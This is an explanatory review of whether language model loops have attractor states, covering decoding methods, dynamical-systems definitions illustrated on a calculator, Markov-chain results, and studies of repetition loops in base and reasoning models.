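# Empirical evidence for attractor states in language model behavior

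## What is a language model loop, and what is an attractor?

In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state or group of states that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small push. For a marble rolling in a bowl, the attractor is the bottom. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have borrowed the word to describe what often happens when a model runs on its own output. The text settles into a recognisable pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a recurring topic. If that pattern is an attractor, runs from other starting points should also reach it and a disturbed run should return to it, but seeing a run settle does not establish either.

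### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

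To write, the program picks one token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For example, after "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77. The cycle repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same throughout, and only the text changes.

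The program still needs a rule for picking a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same input gives the same output every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that the result is generic and often quite repetitive, which is why developers mostly prefer sampling, a random draw in which "all" would come up 44 times in a hundred. But a real vocabulary contains thousands of unlikely tokens, and although each is rare, together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. In slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, greedy decoding completes "The city of Paris is" with "the capital of France", while unrestricted sampling completes it with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

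Two settings allow choices between these extremes. The first is temperature. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the program divides every score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities. A token with score *u* then gets a probability proportional to exp(*u*/*T*). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely, with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27.

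The other setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* at 0.9, "all", "the" and "your" together reach 0.92, so "that" drops out and the probabilities of the remaining three rise to about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. In the Washington slides, sampling at the same setting completes the Paris sentence with "known for its stunning architecture".

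A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Context windows now commonly hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, though the software around a model often sets a smaller limit. Text outside the window has no influence on the next token.

Language models are trained in stages, and the differences between the stages matter for several of the patterns below. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it does not reliably answer requests. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses,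 then on pairs of responses in which people or other models have marked the one they prefer, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The assistant still predicts one token at a time, but assigns different probabilities than the base model.

### How output comes back as input

A loop is any arrangement in which a model's output becomes part or all of its next input. The smallest loop occurs within a single answer, where the model predicts each token from the text so far, including all the tokens it has already generated.

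Experimenters also build loops out of whole texts. They give a model a passage with an instruction such as "continue this" or "paraphrase this", collect the output and feed it back in. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) separates the model, which generates text, from the update rule, which determines what the model reads next. An append update adds each output to a growing transcript, while a replace update keeps only the latest output. If a run starts from text A and the model produces B and then C, the model reads A, then A and B, then A, B and C under the append rule, but A, then B, then C under the replace rule.

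The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of model, so a difference in behavior between two loops may come from the rule. In an append loop, the opening text stays in the model's input and keeps influencing the output, at least until the transcript exceeds the limit (12,000 characters in Kaplanski's main experiments). In a replace loop, once a paraphrase drops a detail, that detail is lost unless the model happens to invent it again.

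The third arrangement is conversation, where each turn goes at the end of the transcript, as in an append loop, but with a label that marks the speaker. Kaplanski treats this as a separate update rule because the labels affect which parts of the transcript the model responds to. In an ordinary chat, a person supplies new text every other turn. If a second copy of the model replaces the person, each copy's replies become the other's input, and nothing new enters from outside after the opening message.

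### An attractor on a pocket calculator

The vocabulary of attractors is easiest to learn on a system with no language in it. Set a calculator to radians, type any number and press the cosine key over and over. The state of a system is everything that determines what it does next, and here the state is just the number on the display. The sequence of numbers in one run is a trajectory. Three trajectories look like this:

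| Presses | Start at 0 | Start at 100 | Settled, then pushed up by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.8391 |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.8623 | 0.6681 |
| 2 | 0.5403 | 0.6507 | 0.7850 |
| 3 | 0.8576 | 0.7957 | 0.7074 |
| 4 | 0.6543 | 0.6998 | 0.7600 |
| 5 | 0.7935 | 0.7650 | 0.7248 |
| 10 | 0.7314 | 0.7355 | 0.7411 |
| 20 | 0.7389 | 0.7390 | 0.7391 |

All three runs approach 0.7391 (more exactly 0.739085). This number is a fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged, because it equals its own cosine. It is also an attractor, as the last column shows. After the display settles, someone adds 0.1 and keeps pressing. The error alternates in sign and shrinks to about 0.014 after five presses and 0.002 after ten. The cosine curve has a slope of about −0.67 near the fixed point, so each press reverses a small error and cuts it by about a third. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states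 from which runs reach it. Here the basin is every real number, since the first press brings any start into the range from −1 to 1 and the second into the range from 0.54 to 1.

With the squaring key, the result depends on the starting number. Starting from 0.9, the display reads 0.81, then 0.656, then 0.430, and approaches 0. Starting from 1.1, it reads 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and grows without limit. Starting from exactly 1, it stays at 1. So 0 is an attractor whose basin is the numbers between −1 and 1. The number 1 is a fixed point but not an attractor, because any small change moves the display away from it, and we can only see this by making such a change.

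Some systems settle into a repeating sequence of states. One example is the rule that multiplies a number *x* by 1 − *x* and then by 3.2. Starting from 0.5, it gives 0.8, 0.512, 0.7995 and 0.5129, then keeps alternating between values very near 0.5130 and 0.7995. If the lower value is changed to 0.55, the sequence moves back toward the same alternation, and every second number is 0.5272, 0.5165, 0.5137. An attractor made up of several states visited in a repeating order is called a limit cycle. A repeating sequence counts as one only if the system returns to it after a small change. A calculator's reciprocal key turns 4 into 0.25 and back into 4 indefinitely, but if the 4 is changed to a 5, the display alternates between 5 and 0.2 and never moves back toward the old pair.

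### From numbers to texts

A replace loop has the same form as the calculator example. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) treat repeated paraphrasing as a rule that turns each text into the next, just as the cosine key turns each number into the next. The state is the text the model receives at that step, as long as the instruction and settings stay the same. In their opening example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly paraphrases a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. The paraphrase begins with "In this way" in the seventh round, "In this manner" in the eighth, and "In this way" again in the ninth.

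That looks like a limit cycle, but the seventh and ninth versions are not quite the same, because the ninth has "a simple majority" where the seventh has "a majority". Researchers have to choose how to measure the closeness of two texts, which is less obvious than the closeness of two numbers. Whatever they measure about a state is called an observable. Wang and colleagues use edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. Others assign each text a topic label and count two texts as the same if they share a label, however different the wording.

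Many experiments represent texts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long, arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Language models use embeddings internally for single tokens, with "sweet" nearer to "honey" than to "soup", and separate programs compute them for whole sentences or passages. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, defines a trajectory as the sequence of embeddings that a loop passes through, but warns that these are only a projection of the loop, which itself runs on text. Two differently worded passages can have nearly the same embedding, so the embeddings in a run can stay almost constant while the wording keeps changing.

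Definitions of an attractor also vary. Kaplanski describes it as a pattern that a loop tends to settle into and return to after small disturbances, which matches the calculator example. Tacheny looks for a stretch of the run in which successive embeddings stay close together and takes their average as the attractor. This is a reasonable way to detect settling, but it doesn't test whether the loop returns after a disturbance. Repeatedly squaring exactly 1 on a calculator would meet this definition, even though a small change to the 1 would make later results move away from it.

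### Four patterns and one question

Four patterns in the behaviour of language models have attracted the word or something close to it.

- **Repetition:** a model writing a long text gets stuck on a word, a sentence or a paragraph and produces it again and again.
- **Mode collapse:** a model that receives an open-ended request many times gives a few similar answers where many different ones would be acceptable.
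- **Convergence in conversation:** two copies of a model, left to talk with no human taking part, drift toward the same topics or the same manner from different openings.
- **Persona stability:** an assistant keeps to one consistent character, or falls back into it after a user has drawn it into another.

The cosine key passes three tests. Runs from widely different starts reach the same value, they stay there, and a run that is pushed off the value comes back to it. The strict mathematical definition may not fit a language model, which picks its words partly at random, but an experimenter can still put the four patterns through similar tests by varying the opening text, running the loop for longer, or inserting foreign text.

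## Can a language model have an attractor in the strict sense?

The answer depends on how the program picks tokens and how much earlier text it keeps. With greedy decoding and a fixed-length window, every run must end in a cycle. If the program samples from all tokens, no run can stay in a pattern forever. Top-p sampling makes it possible again for a run to stay in one permanently. If the transcript keeps growing, no state ever repeats.

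Mathematicians define attractors in different ways. Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) compares several definitions and proposes one with two conditions. A starting point chosen at random must have some chance of ending up in the set, and no smaller set may attract the same starting points, apart from a collection with probability zero. Milnor treats stability as a separate property, so the system doesn't have to return to an attractor after a small push. In one of his examples, a rule moves points around a circle, always in the same direction, with two resting points opposite each other. Each resting point attracts half the circle, so both are attractors, but a slight push forward from either one sends the system on to the other.

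The cosine key's fixed point has a stronger property, which Milnor calls asymptotic stability. Runs that start close to the fixed point stay close, and it attracts every run that starts in the region around it. For texts, this stronger property is the informative one, because if there are finitely many texts and each has some chance of being the starting point, any cycle of texts meets Milnor's two conditions, even a cycle that no other text leads into.

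### Greedy decoding must end in a cycle

Suppose a model reads only the last *K* tokens and the most probable next token is always chosen. Once the window is full, each step adds a token at the end and drops the oldest one. The state is the content of the window, so there are finitely many states, and each has exactly one successor. If a run continues long enough, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat everything that followed it the first time. The run therefore settles into a fixed point or a longer cycle, whatever the model learned in training.

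This guarantee doesn't matter in practice because there are so many possible windows. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) calculates that GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible one-token transitions between windows, which corresponds to about 10⁹⁶²⁸ full windows. A run could in principle pass through an enormous number of them before repeating one.

Real loops can repeat almost at once. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence in a replace loop. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and then back again. Most greedy runs reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. By comparison, if there were only a trillion possible sentences and each were assigned one fixed successor at random, a run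 would typically last about 1.25 million steps before its first repeat.

So something about trained models makes the cycles short and early. Many different texts may lead to the same few successors, in which case the cycles are also attractors. But short cycles can exist without attracting anything. In a revised version of their paper, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) use a toy rule that generates each digit from the previous three. The next digit is 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Of the eight possible windows, 000 and 111 each repeat themselves, 010 and 101 alternate, and 001, 011, 110 and 100 follow one another in a ring. Every run is therefore in a cycle from the start, and no run enters a cycle from outside. If someone changes the last digit of 000, the run joins the ring of four and never returns to 000.

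An experimenter can tell the two possibilities apart by editing a text in the cycle and letting the loop continue. Greedy decoding is also only nearly deterministic in practice, because the hardware can introduce small variations, as Geng and colleagues note.

### Sampling from every token leaves no permanent trap

Under sampling, a window can have more than one possible successor, each with a fixed probability. The next window depends only on the current one and on chance, which makes the process a Markov chain.

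A language model gives every token a probability above zero, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. Any full window can therefore turn into any other within *K* steps, because the program could draw the other window's tokens one after another, however unlikely that is. Zekri and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to prove that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of probabilities, one for each window, that stays the same after a further step. The probabilities approach this distribution in the long run, whatever the opening text. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) gives a matching result for simpler models that predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. If every context can eventually lead to every other and the chain has no fixed period,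 the share of time a single run spends in each context also approaches the stationary distribution.

A run therefore cannot stay in any smaller region permanently. At every point it has at least a fixed minimum chance of leaving within the next *K* tokens, so if it continues without limit, it will eventually leave. The only set of windows that no run ever leaves is the set of all full windows, including every possible window of gibberish.

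Approaching the stationary distribution can take an extremely long time. Zekri and colleagues prove that after *n* steps, the distance from it is at most (1 − 2*ε*)^(⌊*n*/*K*⌋ − 1), where *K* is the window length in tokens and *ε* is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. Suppose the least likely token always had a probability of one in a million, which is a generous assumption. With a window of 2,048 tokens, *ε* would be 10⁻¹²²⁸⁸, and the bound would become informative only after roughly 10¹²²⁹¹ steps.

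Temperature strongly affects how quickly the chain reaches its stationary distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on digits from their toy rule and computed how its probabilities changed from step to step. The chain reached the stationary distribution after 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 steps at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, it had still not reached it after a million steps.

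Zekri and colleagues add in the revised version that reaching the stationary distribution should send a model into a deterministic loop of repetitions, but the theorem doesn't show this. In a stationary distribution, the probabilities have stopped changing, but the run can keep moving between states. A fair coin is in its stationary distribution from the first toss and does not start repeating. The temperature results also count against the claim, because higher temperatures bring the chain to its stationary distribution sooner, while low temperatures and greedy decoding favor repetition.

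### Regions that runs leave slowly

The useful concept for a sampled loop is a metastable state, a region that a random process stays in for a long time but eventually leaves. Suppose a conversation has drifted to a topic and has a 0.02 probability of leaving it on each turn. The mean stay is 1/0.02, or 50 turns, and the probability of staying for 30 turns in a row is 0.98^30, or about 0.55. In a 30-turn experiment, more than half of the runs that start on the topic would never leave it, and their transcripts would look the same as if leaving were impossible.

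Longer runs and more runs both help. If 20 runs each stay in the state for 30 turns, that is 600 turns without an exit. An exit probability of 0.005 per turn would produce this result about 5% of the time, so a mean stay much shorter than 200 turns is unlikely, but the data cannot show that the stay is endless. The calculation also assumes a constant chance of leaving on every turn. In a real conversation that chance could fall as the transcript fills up with the same material, so the timing of exits is worth recording as well as their number.

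Runs can gather in a region even though each of them keeps leaving it. If runs outside the region enter it with probability 0.10 per turn, and runs inside leave with probability 0.02, then in the long run 0.10/(0.10 + 0.02), or 83%, of runs are inside at any moment. After 30 turns the share is about 82% if all runs started outside and 84% if all started inside, so the starting point barely matters by then. Researchers can estimate such probabilities from transcripts once they have sorted turns into states. For example, *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) models conversations as Markov chains to measure how consistently a state persists.

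By itself, a long stay in one state is weak evidence of attraction, because a slowly changing text also stays near its starting point for a long time. If a metastable state behaves like an attractor, runs that enter it from different places become hard to tell apart, and small disturbances fade, well before the typical run leaves.

### Top-p sampling can close the exits

Top-p sampling gives every token outside a set of the most likely ones a probability of exactly zero, so it no longer follows that any context window can lead to any other.

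Suppose a text has repeated a 20-token sentence so often that the model gives each of its tokens, in turn, a probability of 0.95. Under unrestricted sampling, the sentence repeats exactly the next time with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. With top-p at 0.9, the most probable token reaches the threshold by itself and the program discards the rest, so the sentence keeps repeating exactly as long as these probabilities stay above 0.9.

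Welleck and colleagues prove a related result about the special token that ends a text. Under a condition that common designs meet, a model gives this token at least some minimum probability at every step, so unrestricted sampling eventually ends the text. They then construct a small network that always ranks the end token last. Any method that drops at least the lowest-ranked token at every step never picks it, so the text never ends, even though unrestricted sampling from the same network would end it. The proof uses one artificial network, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but their tests on models trained on Wikipedia articles suggest that it also occurs in practice.

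If some transitions have zero probability, there may be several sets of texts that a run can enter but not leave. Such a set may be a single repeated sentence or a very large collection of varied texts. The opening text can determine which set the run ends in, so attractors with separate basins are possible even though the process is random.

Truncated sampling allows traps, but most of the loops that Geng and colleagues ran had not entered a small one after 500 steps. They ran 450 rephrasing loops with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. In the last 50 steps, between 5% and 11% of the loops produced three or fewer different sentences, depending on where the opening sentences came from. Between 66% and 76% were still producing sentences that had not appeared earlier in the run. The few loops that looked stuck might have escaped if they had run longer.

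### A growing transcript never repeats a state

In an append loop or an ordinary conversation, the state is the whole growing transcript, so no state can recur, even if the model writes the same word forever. In the chain that Zekri and colleagues describe, a run visits each text shorter than the window at most once, and the results about long-run behavior apply only once the window is full. Many experiments stop well before then. Thirty replies of 200 words come to about 8,000 tokens, a small part of a window that holds hundreds of thousands.

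In such a loop, only an observable, such as the topic or wording of the latest reply, can settle. Two transcripts can match on that observable and still continue differently. For example, a model that has written a sentence once may well move on, but the same model may write it again if its transcript already contains fifty copies, even though the latest sentence is the same in both cases.

Some observables also settle no matter what the model writes. The average embedding of all replies so far is one of them, because the fiftieth reply makes up only a fiftieth of the average. A running average of dice rolls settles in the same way, even though the rolls stay random. Overlapping measurements have a similar but milder effect. Kaplanski's main observable is the last 4,000 characters of the text, which covers six or seven steps of the loop, so two consecutive measurements share most of their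 text and will look similar even if the newest output is quite different.

### A simple model of return

If an observable is a single number, such as a score for how formal a reply is, a linear model gives a first estimate of how strongly it returns to a typical value:

*x*(*t*+1) = *a*·*x*(*t*) + *b* + noise

Here *x*(*t*) is the score at step *t*, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* lies between −1 and 1, the score has an equilibrium at *b*/(1 − *a*), and apart from the noise, each step multiplies the distance from it by *a*. If *a* is also positive, the half-life, which is the number of steps it takes the distance to halve, is ln 2/(−ln *a*).

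With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 1, the equilibrium is 5. If a very formal passage is inserted and raises the score to 9, the expected scores on the next three steps are 8.2, 7.56 and 7.05. The expected distance from equilibrium has a half-life of about 3.1 steps. A negative *a* makes the score overshoot and alternate, as the cosine key does near its fixed point. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the score doesn't tend to return after a disturbance, and noise moves it at random. The logarithm of the absolute value of *a* is the simplest case of a Lyapunov exponent, a measure of how fast small differences grow or shrink.

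Researchers can estimate *a* by plotting each score against the previous one and fitting a line, but measurement noise alone can produce a slope below one, so such a slope isn't enough to show return. Suppose each run has its own constant score, so there is no return and the true *a* is 1. If the variance of the measurement error is a quarter of the variance of the true scores, the fitted slope across runs is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, which implies a half-life of 3.1 steps even though the true scores never change. This happens because the highest measurements are high partly due to positive errors, and the errors in the next measurements are usually smaller.

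Comparing scores that are more steps apart can expose the error. If the scores really do return, with *a* = 0.8, the correlation between them falls from 0.8 at one step apart to 0.64 at two and 0.51 at three. If the scores are constant but measured with error, the correlation stays at 0.8 at every distance.

The case *a* = 0 is misleading in a different way. Each score is then drawn around *b*, independent of the previous one. Runs from very different starts look alike after a single step and a disturbance vanishes immediately, so the process passes any simple test of convergence. A model would behave like this if it wrote one of its usual paragraphs every time, regardless of the text it received. The pattern would be real, but it would come from the model's default tendencies rather than from feeding its output back.

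### What the researchers claim, and how to test it

Tacheny and Kaplanski both use the vocabulary carefully. Tacheny writes that he has redefined trajectory, attractor and regime through measurements on embeddings instead of using the classical definitions. The classical theorems assume that a rule is smooth or doesn't stretch distances too much, and nobody can check this for a prompt and a language model. His definitions cover only runs of finite length, not behavior in the limit. They also describe a prompt, a model and its sampling settings together, so a stable region is not a property of the model alone.

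Kaplanski prefers "attractor-like" and says that his patterns are measurements in embedding space, "not mechanistic proofs" of classical attractors inside a model. He sets four criteria:

- A classifier must predict with at least 70% accuracy which group of similar texts a run will end in.
- The run must revisit or stay in a region clearly more than a null model does, meaning a comparison process without the supposed effect.
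- The level of recurrence must fall in the same broad class with at least two of three embedding programs.
- The run must contract, return or collapse into little variety.

A pattern counts as attractor-like if it meets three of the four criteria. None of the criteria requires a deliberate disturbance, and Kaplanski studies such disturbances separately.

Six tests cover these requirements and the problems described above.

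| Test | What the experimenter does | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence from varied starts | Begins runs from very different texts and compares where they go | A pattern that the opening text already contained |
| Persistence | Continues well past the point of settling and records exits | A passing phase |
| Return after a disturbance | Changes a settled run and lets it continue | A cycle or slow drift that attracts nothing |
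| Comparison with the stochastic floor and null models | Repeats the analysis on undisturbed, shuffled and no-feedback runs | Random sampling, or habits that need no loop |
| Robustness to the observable | Uses other embeddings, labels or lengths of text | A result of the measuring method |
| Prediction of new runs | Fits a description to some runs and tests it on others | A description that fits only the runs behind it |

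The stochastic floor is how often two undisturbed runs from the same start end differently through random sampling alone. It is about 35% in Kaplanski's main append setting. If 50% of disturbed runs in that setting end somewhere new, the disturbance accounts for only about 15 of those 50 percentage points.

A shuffled null model puts a run's outputs in random order. If the shuffled copy stays in a region for at least as long at a stretch as the real run does, the order of the outputs is no evidence that anything holds the run there. A no-feedback null model collects the same number of outputs without returning any of them to the model, which tests for the case *a* = 0. For return after a disturbance, a random walk is a useful comparison, because lines fitted to short random walks also tend to have slopes below one.

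Predicting where new runs will end is a demanding test if they come from new families of prompts. Kaplanski used a classifier to predict, from the tenth step of a paraphrasing loop, which of twelve groups the run would end in. Accuracy was 90% when the classifier had already seen runs from the same families of prompts and 60% when it had not, so much of the apparent success came from recognizing the family.

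Geng and colleagues fitted a Markov chain to the first half of each 500-step run and used its stationary distribution to predict how often each sentence would appear in the second half. On all three sets of texts, these predictions were less accurate than assuming that the first-half frequencies would stay the same. The chains partly predicted how long a run would take to return to a sentence, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.73, but the runs had not settled into a stationary pattern.

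## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

Once a text contains the same sentence twice, a language model usually gives a third copy a higher probability than it gave the second. Experimenters have measured this feedback in many models. It explains why loops last but not why the first repetition occurs, which seems to have different causes in different kinds of loop.

### Each copy makes the next more likely

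In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared decoding methods on 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million parameters, generated the continuations from the openings of web pages. A continuation counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. With greedy decoding, 73.7% of continuations were repetitive, compared with 0.2% for unrestricted sampling, 0.4% for top-p sampling at 0.95 and 0.3% for human text. Sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the time, raised the rate to 8.9%.

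A phrase's probability rose with each repetition in the input for the vast majority of phrases tested, even random ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, studied the same effect for whole sentences. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles, in which only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, repeated each one 100 times, and compared the probability of every token with its probability in the first copy. After a single copy, more than 90% of tokens in all three sets had become more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then leveled off.

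The probability of a sentence rose faster and higher with repetition if the sentence was probable to begin with. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops, because it produces probable sentences and never picks a less likely token that could break the pattern.

### Where the copying comes from

One likely cause is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An attention head is a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose the text reads "I love oranges. I love". One head has already marked the position of "oranges" as following "love". At the second "love", an induction head finds that mark and raises the score of the token there, "oranges". This requires only a match, so it also works on nonsense, such as the random strings that Xu and colleagues tested. Each further copy adds another matching position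 that points to the same next token.

This copying is useful for names and set phrases, which recur in ordinary documents. But it may not be the only mechanism behind repetition. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares loops that follow ordinary text with loops induced by examples of repetition in the prompt. Different internal mechanisms produced the same behavior, and they could compete, overlap or act as backups for each other. Attention heads also contributed differently to the first repetitions than to later cycles. If a remedy switches off one component, another may therefore keep the loop going.

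*Repetition Neurons* (2024) looks for individual units of the network, called neurons, that are involved in repetition. The study collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. It defined the onset of repetition as the second occurrence of the repeated passage and kept only texts with at least 50 tokens before and after that point. Neurons that are much more active after the onset than before it are candidates, but their extra activity could be a result of the loop rather than its cause. Changing a neuron is a better test of whether it causes repetition, and *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) does this by editing weights. It also distinguishes tight loops, in which the model keeps producing the same output, from soft loops, in which the numbering of a list continues but many of the entries become the same answer.

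Fu and colleagues offered a different account in 2021, using a simplified language model in which the next word depends only on the current word. Some words, which they call high-inflow words, are very likely to follow many others. A text that leaves such a word soon returns to it, and the most probable path from there is the same as before. This could explain why short cycles occur. But in the simplified model, the chance of another repetition is the same after fifty copies as after one, so it cannot produce the rising probabilities found in the experiments. For this reason, Xu and colleagues object that real models use much more of the preceding text.

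The training data matters too. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and repetition in the output. Randomly blocking attention to repeated words during training made loops much rarer. The paper argues that earlier remedies, aimed at high-inflow words or self-reinforcement, worked because they all penalized repetition in the training data.

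### How long a loop lasts

The effect of the feedback depends on how fast the chance of leaving falls. If a run had a 10% chance of leaving the loop at every repetition, about 0.5% of runs (0.9^50) would still be in the loop after 50 repetitions. If the chance instead started at 10% and fell as 0.1/*n*², to 2.5% at the second repetition and 0.1% at the tenth, about 84% of runs would never leave.

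| Repetitions | Chance of leaving stays at 0.1 | Falls as 0.1/*n* | Falls as 0.1/*n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% still in the loop | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 63.2% | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% | 46.9% | 84.4% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 84.3% |

Every run in the middle column eventually leaves, even though the chance of leaving falls with each repetition, because the sum of 0.1/*n* grows without limit. Some runs stay forever only if the chances of leaving, added up over all repetitions, come to a finite total, as they do for 0.1/*n*².

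A finite context window rules out a permanent loop as long as the program samples from all tokens. A window of 2,048 tokens holds about 100 copies of a 20-token sentence. After that, each new copy pushes out an old one, so the input stays the same from one repetition to the next and the chance of leaving the loop stops falling. In the example, it would level off at about one in 100,000, so the runs still in the loop would stay for another 100,000 repetitions on average, or two million tokens, which no user could tell from a permanent loop.

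In real models the chance usually stops falling much earlier. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) ran greedy decoding on two small base models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, from 40 prompts each. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically of 22 or 23 tokens. Farid then found the point in each cycle where the repeated token's raw score was closest to that of its nearest rival. At temperature *T*, a gap of Δ between the two scores gives the rival odds of exp(−Δ/*T*) against the repeated token. In GPT-2, the median gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In most loops it then leveled off, with a median final value of 4.2.

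Farid also fitted a simplified model in which a GPT-2 loop offers about three such chances to leave per cycle. With a gap of 4.2, the mean stay in the loop is roughly 23 cycles at a temperature of 1, 1,500 cycles at 0.5 and 400,000 cycles at 0.3. A modest drop in temperature can therefore turn a brief repetition into a loop that outlasts any realistic output.

Models also differ greatly in how likely they are to leave a loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, computed the chance of leaving after 200 repetitions in eleven models. The median was about 10% per repetition in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.016% in Qwen3-8B, which correspond to mean stays of 10 and about 6,300 repetitions.

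These figures are for unrestricted sampling. Top-p sampling at 0.9 can exclude every token that would break the loop. With that setting, Chen and Wang found that the typical loop became permanent after 5–110 repetitions, depending on the model. Also lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduced the range to 3–38 repetitions.

### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became less common as developers trained larger models on better data, but returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. It counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the rates under greedy decoding (temperature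 0).

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

QwQ-32B's rate of looping rises from 4% under the strict definition to 49% if a loop is any 10-token sequence repeated at least ten times. But nearly all the extra cases that Pipis and colleagues inspected were harmless, such as a formula that the solution needed many times.

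Within each family that came in several sizes, the smaller models looped more. Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on text from a larger "teacher", did not preserve the teacher's low rate. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop about as often as the teacher. Hard problems also produced more loops than easy ones, 51% against 13% for OpenThinker3-1.5B. The Phi-4 models instead looped more on easy problems, because they often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to give it.

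In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, including long divisions and Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Unlike other work, they found no significant correlation between a model's size and its tendency to loop. Part of the disagreement is explained by the type of loop, since their figures separate statement loops, which repeat sentences, from numerical loops, which repeat digits.

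| Family and kind of loop | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, statement | 44.9% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, numerical | 17.1% | 19.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3, statement | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3, numerical | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.4% |

Statement loops become rarer as model size increases in both families, which is consistent with the results of Pipis and colleagues, but numerical loops do not. Statement loops also occur mainly in reasoning models. The base version of Qwen3-8B produced them in only 1.7% of cases, but it produced numerical loops in 20.6%, slightly more often than the reasoning version. Among the closed models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% in their reasoning modes, and almost all of these loops were numerical.

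Farid found that the gap that holds a loop in place grew with model size, from a median of 3.0 in Pythia-70M to 4.8 in Pythia-1B. This seems to conflict with Pipis and colleagues' result, but they counted how many responses contain a loop, while Farid measured how hard it is to leave one that has already formed. A larger model may enter loops less often and still be slower to leave them. The two studies also used different models, so their results don't settle whether this is the case.

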